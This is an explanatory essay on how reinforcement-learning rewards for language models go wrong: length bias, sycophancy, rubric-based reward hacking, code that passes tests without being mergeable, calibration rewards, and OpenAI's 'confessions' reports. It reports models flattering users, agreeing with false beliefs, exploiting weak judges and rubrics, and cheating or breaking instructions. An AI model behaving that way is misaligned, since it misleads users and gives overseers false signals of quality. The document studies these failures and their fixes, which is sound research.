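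They then trained the model again with a rescaled reward:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The score was 92.8, at an average of 1,178 tokens.

The method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, because subtracting a length penalty would let the model raise its score just by writing very little. With multiplication, a useless answer scores close to zero however short it is, so brevity helps only when the answer is good. Comparing each answer with the others in its group also allows long answers to prompts that need them.

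For chat, α was only 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as the group's average loses about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one. Even this small penalty can matter, because the original reward is a logistic function of how far an answer's score exceeds that of a reference answer, and it flattens out near 1. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, while going from 7 to 8 points raises it by less than 0.0006. Once most answers score far above the reference, doubling the length to gain one more point lowers the reward overall. This probably explains why answers first grew during training and then shrank.

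The Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length, so any bias the judge had toward longer answers would have worked against the shorter ones. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the two methods tied on Arena-Hard at about 86. But on length-controlled AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9, while training with the rescaled reward raised it to 44.1.

The results were similar on maths, where an automatic check replaces the AI judge. After ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 92.1% on MATH500, using 5,006 tokens per problem. With the rescaled reward, it scored 94.0% using 1,764. Results on code were less favourable. On one test, the rescaled reward cut length by about a third but lowered the score slightly, from 42.4 to 41.6.

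Length and quality therefore don't have to trade off, at least at first. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker wastes no effort, so she can do more of one task only by working harder or doing less of another. A model that writes 2,343 tokens where 1,178 would do can cut many of them before it loses anything useful. The trade-off does eventually appear. In maths tests with α = 1, answers got much shorter but improved much less over the starting model.

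### Whether length crowds anything out

The most certain loss is the reader's time. The extra 1,172 tokens in the Qwen3-8B answers are nearly 900 words, which take almost four minutes to read in full.

One could reasonably reply that people benefit from those minutes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. The analysis measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. A rater who prefers an answer with two more relevant facts isn't biased. But unpredictable text needn't be true or useful. An answer that wrongly says women in New Zealand won the vote in 1902 may score higher on this measure than one that gives the correct year, 1893.

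Extra length sometimes improves accuracy. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, studied models that answer questions about images. Ordinary wordiness didn't improve accuracy at any model size. Models that reasoned step by step at length beat DatologyAI's own concise models in four of eight groups of tasks at 2 billion parameters, but in only one of eight at 4 billion. DatologyAI sells the kind of data curation that produced the concise models, so it has an interest in this result.

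Losing concision makes answers worse, but it isn't quite crowding out, because the reward penalizes concision rather than ignoring it. Padding could crowd out a warning or an example when an answer has a length limit, but none of these studies measured that.

The evidence that length bias lowers accuracy is mixed. When Fein and colleagues removed the length signal from their reward models and picked the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Zheng and colleagues' corrected scorer raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 49.2% when picking from 16 solutions, and the solutions it chose were 44% shorter. But they had also retrained the scorer to recognise correct steps, and a simple length penalty left accuracy at 44.8%. The clearest harm is on very easy problems. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a study in which RLHF-trained models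 wrote out long, unnecessary calculations and often made mistakes in them, so they were less accurate than when they answered directly.

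## Measuring what the reward pays for: agreement with the user

Length bias is fairly easy to measure because a program can count words. Sycophancy is harder to measure because a model that agrees with the user may just be giving a correct answer. Agreement is sycophantic only when the user's view is false or unsound.

A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may not know the right one. Suppose a user writes, "I think women in New Zealand won the vote in 1902, but I'm not sure", and the model replies that 1902 is correct. To tell sycophancy from ignorance, we can ask the same question without the guess. If the model now gives the correct year, 1893, the guess changed its answer. If it answers 1902 again, it probably doesn't know the date.

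Sycophancy is measured by how much a model's error rate over many questions rises when users suggest wrong answers. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong on its own and 35% wrong after false suggestions, ignorance accounts for the first 20 points and sycophancy for the other 15.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar check with famous poems, using only those whose authors the AI assistants could name when asked. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that knew the real author still discussed it as Plath's. All five assistants in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, showed several kinds of sycophancy.

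### What raters and reward models prefer

The usual explanation is that raters like answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used these features to predict which answer the rater chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

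The researchers also compared replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, though for the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time. So the 95% probably reflects a preference for detail as much as for agreement. The agreeing replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

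A simple model accounts for this pattern. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a points for agreeing with the user and c points for being correct. An agreeing answer then outscores a disagreeing one by a − c when the user is wrong and by a + c when the user is right. A developer can measure both gaps and solve for a and c. For example, if the gaps are −0.4 and 1.6, then a is 0.6 and c is 1.0. This reward model favours correcting false beliefs on average, but its bias towards agreement will decide the result on hard questions where it can't tell which answer is right and c is close to zero.

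Newer work suggests that raters' bias is weaker than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time.

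| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

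In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims, as they should. The datasets differ most on invalid claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement and the raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly opposed it. A developer therefore can't assume she knows whether her own raters are biased. Even a justified preference for agreement can cause a problem if most of the users in a dataset are right, because a reward model may then learn that agreement is good in itself, a rule that is easier to learn than the facts.

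### How raters' bias becomes a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices produce a reward that favours sycophancy. They consider a question on which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show which group raters prefer. For each such pair, P is the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. They define the raters' bias as the average of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), over all these pairs.

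In the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. So if the model fits the raters' choices exactly, the raters' bias equals the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If the model fits only roughly, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large enough compared with the fitting errors.

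The gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of their comparisons with corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so badly argued that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, because the 10% that almost always lose lower the average more than the other 90% raise it.

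When optimisation is strong, the average gap also doesn't reliably predict whether training will increase agreement. By the covariance identity, training makes agreement more common whenever the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections, and the highest-scoring answers contribute most to that average. In the example, if corrections score zero and β = 1, the average is 1.35 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so training would increase agreement even though the average gap is negative. A developer should compare these exponential averages at the β she plans to use.

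### Testing reward models with 64 answers of each kind

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took questions from standard knowledge tests and added pressure from the user, either a wrong guess or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 meant to be accurate, and scored all 128.

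The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They next used best-of-N with a different language model to test the effect of selecting answers by reward. Raising N made the chosen answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on the others, which were the majority in this test. The same optimisation pressure therefore makes a model more sycophantic on some questions and more accurate on others.

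The 30–40% figure has some weaknesses. The researchers gave the model different instructions for the two kinds of answer and didn't control for tone or length, so the agreeing answers may have sounded more encouraging. At least one question, which asked for the model's favourite colour after the user had guessed blue, has no right answer. But the gaps predicted the direction of change in another model's answers, which is what a developer most needs from such a test.

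Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results. Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, while reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat them. The starting models and prompts differed, so the reward alone doesn't determine the result.

A small calculation shows how the two groups of prompts combine. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with a false belief. If agreement earns one extra point and β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e, or about 2.72. Their share becomes

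0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%

Now suppose that agreement earns the extra point on 35% of prompts and corrections earn it on the other 65%.

| β | Agreement where the reward favours it | Agreement where the reward favours correction | Agreement over all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1% | 34% |

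Mild optimisation slightly reduces overall sycophancy, and harder optimisation brings the rate close to 35%, the share of prompts on which the reward favours agreement. A base policy that agreed half the time would therefore become less sycophantic overall at any of these values of β. But on that 35% of prompts, the model ends up almost always telling users they are right when they are wrong.

### Raters who judge replies to their own questions

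Raters may prefer agreement because they like answers that seem supportive, regardless of their own beliefs, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues point out that a shared mistake is most likely when the rater is the user, as when people rate a chatbot's replies to their own prompts. They conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic rewards than ratings from others, but they haven't tested this.

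The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues offers some support. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only +3.4 in HH-RLHF. But the overall gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in their topics and answers as well as their raters. A clean test would be to show the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to someone else.

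### A penalty on agreement

The most direct repair is to subtract λ points from any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

λ = β × log(average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) among correcting answers)

If this is negative, λ is zero, because training would reduce sycophancy anyway. In the example where agreement earns one extra point, λ is 1. The penalty cancels the extra point, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. Among both agreeing and non-agreeing answers, the reward still favours those that are clearer or more helpful. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training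 would have produced.

A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not suit new prompts, so they also propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. The single λ guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't rise on average.

Both versions need a detector for whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. If the detector doesn't check that the belief is false, the penalty will also train the model to contradict users who are right. Endorsement is difficult to detect because it can be indirect, as when an answer mentions only the evidence in the belief's favour.

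A detector that misses even a small share of agreeing answers can make the penalty much less effective. Suppose it misses a fifth of them in the example, perhaps because they are subtle. With β = 1, the penalty then reduces agreement from 54% to 37%, instead of to 30%. With β = 0.25, it reduces agreement only from 96% to 83%, and the detector misses nearly all of the agreement that remains. The 92% accuracy of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader would therefore not be reassuring under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agreement penalty did reduce sycophancy under best-of-N, but they haven't tested their own version or measured its possible side effects.

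The penalty also preserves whatever sycophancy the model already had. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. The table averages the results over the three models. In the middle stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers.

| Kind of sycophancy | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
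| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Sparing the user's feelings or accepting their framing in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, which allows for changes in either direction. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who wants less of it has to change the example answers or set a larger penalty.

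These models all learned from preferences through DPO or a variant, so the results may not hold for large models that companies train with separate reward models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with Yang and colleagues' findings, since alignment tuning often includes supervised fine-tuning.

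### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

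OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

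Adding a signal to a reward is a simple way to cause crowding out, because it lowers the relative weight of every existing signal even if the developer doesn't change them. The users giving the ratings were also judging replies to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

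OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward and was likely to miss the same faults. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

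Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. Blocking releases on testers' judgement is probably the most useful of these changes, because it could also catch faults that nobody has written a test for yet.

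### Training for warmth and watching accuracy

A developer can get agreement without intending to reward it, by rewarding a quality that tends to go with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the rewrites. They didn't use a reward, but they still trained for one quality and measured another.

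The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. After the warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models'.

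When the user suggested a wrong answer, warm models made 11 points more errors. They already made about 7 points more when nobody had suggested an answer, so only about 4 points are additional sycophancy. Warmth training therefore harmed accuracy mostly in other ways.

Several checks support the conclusion that warmth itself was responsible:

- Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.
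- The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- Simply instructing models to be warm had a similar effect, though a weaker and less consistent one.

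The biggest remaining doubt is whether the rewrites softened corrections, which a rewrite can do without stating anything false. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals. If many did soften corrections, the models learned to be evasive as well as warm. That would still matter to developers, because they would probably produce their own training examples in much the same way.

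Scores on standard tests barely changed, so a developer who relied only on those tests would miss the damage and conclude that warmth does almost no harm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an actual reward. They chose 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a version of Claude write a grading rubric for each. They didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on scores from an AI judge that used these rubrics. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge and 36.9% with rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

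The effect is small, and the researchers selected the values to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer can read a rubric before using it, and deleting a line like the one about contentious corrections takes almost no effort.

### Whether sycophancy is falling

Measurements from 2026 don't show a general decline in sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more reasons for their view than against it. It also found a slight upward trend since 2024, which was not statistically significant. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

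The differences between models are much larger than any trend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 single messages designed to invite sycophancy, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so a very low rate is possible, at least in a short exchange where the model has no information about the user. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers whose products store information about users should test them with that information included.

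Longer conversations are harder for current models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the replies. The models were often sycophantic, but the rates aren't typical of everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario, and if another model had failed on only one, they kept that one.

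Sycophancy levels from different tests aren't comparable either. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. A developer can avoid this problem by running the same test on her model before and after each change.

Anyone measuring sycophancy should also measure warmth. Many tests count any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as sycophancy, so Pulipaka and colleagues scored warmth and sycophancy separately. If a user says his friends mocked him for believing that the earth is flat, a good reply would say that the earth is round and also recognise that the mockery hurt. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the models became less sycophantic but also colder.

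## Rewarding more qualities, or rewarding them separately

When a reward doesn't measure accuracy, the obvious fix is to check accuracy and reward it. A developer could have a second model split each answer into factual claims and look them up, then add the result to the reward. How well this works depends heavily on how she combines the two.

Suppose she rewards the share of claims that are true. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, while an answer with a single safe claim scores 1, so the model learns to write very little. If she rewards the number of true claims instead, false claims cost nothing and the model learns to write as many claims as it can. A better rule gives one point for each true claim and takes away k points for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true then adds, on average,

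p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3, a claim is worth including if it is more than 75% likely to be true. The right k depends on the reader. Someone checking a drug dose needs a much higher k than someone looking for ideas. If a model stated how likely each claim was to be true, readers could set their own threshold.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The usual reward for questions with known answers is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Confidence doesn't affect this reward, so it is an unmeasured quality, and the model loses no points for a wild guess.

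Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and trained it on this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

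p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, and the model can't change the second by adjusting its confidence, so it does best by reporting its confidence honestly. This depends on squaring the difference. If the penalty were just the distance between q and c, a model that was 70% sure would do best by claiming 100%.

Used alone, the penalty can favor wrong answers. The leftover term p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model that was 50% sure of its answer could do better by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. Adding a point for a right answer removes this incentive. With honest confidence, the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p², so a likelier answer always earns more. If a right answer earned only half a point, nonsense would again beat any answer less than 50% likely to be right. Damani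 and colleagues prove that the method works with any bounded penalty that makes honesty optimal, provided the reward for correctness is large enough. No fixed reward is large enough for a logarithmic penalty, because that penalty is unbounded.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the groups.

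| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

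The model in the second row was wrong on 37% and 46% of the questions, so its errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The comparison is a little unfair because this model was never trained to state its confidence. But prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced the HotpotQA error to 0.34.

Calibration improves a lot while accuracy falls by about one point, at least on familiar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 on the other tests is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In a version trained on maths, a short warm-up on example analyses of uncertainty gave the best calibration on unrelated tests, but accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward and still lists keeping accuracy as one of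 its goals.

### How models exploit rubrics

For the many questions with no single right answer to check, developers increasingly use a rubric for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Among the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, the researchers counted those that all three frontier models rejected.

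With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for content that an answer implied but never stated, and for text on roughly the right topic.

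The rubrics themselves were the larger problem, and a better judge didn't solve it. The three frontier models compared the medical answers a model gave before and after it was trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

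This looks very much like crowding out, and the rubrics' weighting may explain it. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% for being true or for leaving something out. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. A rubric for the question about women's suffrage in New Zealand might give points for naming Kate Sheppard, mentioning the petitions and giving the year 1893. An answer that put the date at "1893, or 1902 by some accounts" could still get every point despite the false date.

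Mahmoud and colleagues used AI judges throughout, ran each training set-up only once, and present the link with the rubrics' weights as a correlation. However, AI judges have often favoured longer answers, and here they preferred the shorter ones. A developer could easily have missed the decline, because the strong-judge model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, kept rising to the end of training. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something.

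One proposed repair, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice. This makes particular criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add missing ones. Its measure of exploitation compares the training judge with a stronger judge on the same criteria, so it would not reveal a missing criterion either. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. These two seem more promising for the problem with the strong judge, as does the simpler step of adding criteria that penalise false or irrelevant content.

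### Code that passes its tests

Rewarding code for passing tests avoids many of the problems with AI judges, but tests cover only part of what programmers want.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The model's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

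These results show that tests miss some qualities, but not that rewarding code for passing tests makes those qualities worse. By the covariance identity, that depends on whether code that passes tends to be worse in other ways. In METR's sample it didn't. Formatting problems affected 75% of the attempts that passed and 73% of those that failed, and documentation problems affected 75% and 89%, respectively. On these figures, a reward for passing tests would leave formatting about the same and perhaps improve documentation slightly. But 15 attempts are far too few to be confident, and they were attempts at different tasks, whereas the identity compares attempts at the same task.

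A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they also rejected 32% of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newer models were also improving at more than passing tests, with most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 coming in code quality.

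Most research on improving AI-written code has not checked for crowding out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also reran many of the techniques, including one that repeatedly sends code back to the model with warnings from an analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. This technique reduced the warnings, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. When Kadam compared 66 techniques with best-of-N using the same amount of computation, only one was clearly better on its own target, about as many as chance would produce.

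Newer benchmarks try to measure whether code is mergeable. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined what an acceptable solution would be, and the grading combines tests with rubrics. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reported at launch that even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which only runs tests, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. The FrontierCode tasks are also harder, so stricter grading explains only part of the difference. A rubric that works well in a benchmark may also stop working when it is used as a reward, as the medical answers showed.

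### Splitting the work between two agents

An employer who can't measure everything can also put the measurable work and the rest in different jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. They show that if one worker is to supply less attention in total, she should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other worker should get all the easiest (Proposition 6). They also show that the two jobs should differ (Proposition 7). The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks has the lighter load and the weaker incentives.

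A worker neglects any task that pays less per unit of attention than her others, so every task in a job needs an equally strong reward. If a job with strong rewards includes one badly measured task, the employer has to attach a strong reward to a noisy measure, and the worker's pay depends heavily on luck. Grouping the badly measured tasks into a separate job avoids this.

The part of the argument about luck doesn't apply to a language model, but separation could still help by stopping the reward for one output from distorting another. In the third row of the calibration table, for example, one model answered the questions and a second model, trained on those answers, estimated how likely each was to be right. Separation was no better here than one well-designed reward. The estimates were nearly as good as those of the single model trained with the Brier penalty, but slightly worse on unfamiliar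 questions, and the developer had to train and run two large models.

OpenAI's work on "confessions", published in December 2025, rewards two outputs of the same model separately. After its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for the main answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations that could lead it to make up facts, cheat or break instructions. When the model misbehaved, it often admitted this in its report, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

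The reports reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. They are also little help when the model has learned something false, such as that women in New Zealand won the vote in 1902, because it can't report an error it doesn't detect. The same network produces both the answer and the report, so habits learned for one can spread to the other, as the habit of following hints spread between arithmetic questions.

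Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Tone and accuracy can't be separated in a chatbot's answer either, because whichever model writes a sentence determines both how friendly it is and whether its dates are right.

### Forbidding things and setting limits

Employers also restrict what workers may do. In Propositions 3 and 4, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider private activities, such as personal phone calls, that an employer can ban but can't ration. The employer should allow an activity if the worker gains more from it than the employer loses in working time.

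Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the employer, and t hours of a private activity are worth √t to the worker. If her commission is 0.8 per hour of work, she will spend 0.39 hours on the activity, which is worth 0.63 to her, so the employer should allow it. If her commission is only 0.4, she will spend 1.56 hours on it, which is worth 1.25 to her, so the employer should ban it. Doubling the activity's value to her would change neither decision. The decision depends on how much time she would spend on the activity, and that depends on how well the main job pays. When work is hard to measure, commissions are low and bans are more useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this partly explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

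Like an employer, a developer can forbid behaviour that is easy to detect, such as editing the tests that grade a program. But a ban improves a model's work less than it improves a worker's. Workers who are banned from making phone calls spend that time on the job instead. If a developer bans some of a model's answers, the exact solution of the training objective raises the probability of every other answer by the same factor, including the other bad ones.

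Constrained training is more flexible. The developer sets a floor for accuracy, such as 90%, instead of guessing how many points accuracy should be worth, and maximises the rest of the reward subject to that floor. The best policy is the usual solution of the training objective, with λ points added to the reward of every accurate answer. The training procedure raises λ while accuracy is below the floor and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while accuracy is above it.

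In the New Zealand example, keeping accuracy at its original 80% takes λ = 0.85, which cancels out the wrong paragraph's higher score. Raising accuracy to 90% takes λ = 1.66 with β = 1, but only 1.05 with β = 0.25. A developer who instead fixed λ at 1 would get 82% accuracy with β = 1 and 88% with β = 0.25. With an accuracy floor, she doesn't have to reset λ herself whenever she changes β or the reward model.

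The same method can cap a quality that is good only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues combined several reward models, found the score on each above which answers stopped improving, and adjusted how much each one counted during training to keep the model from exceeding those scores. Finding those scores requires some better measure of quality to compare against.

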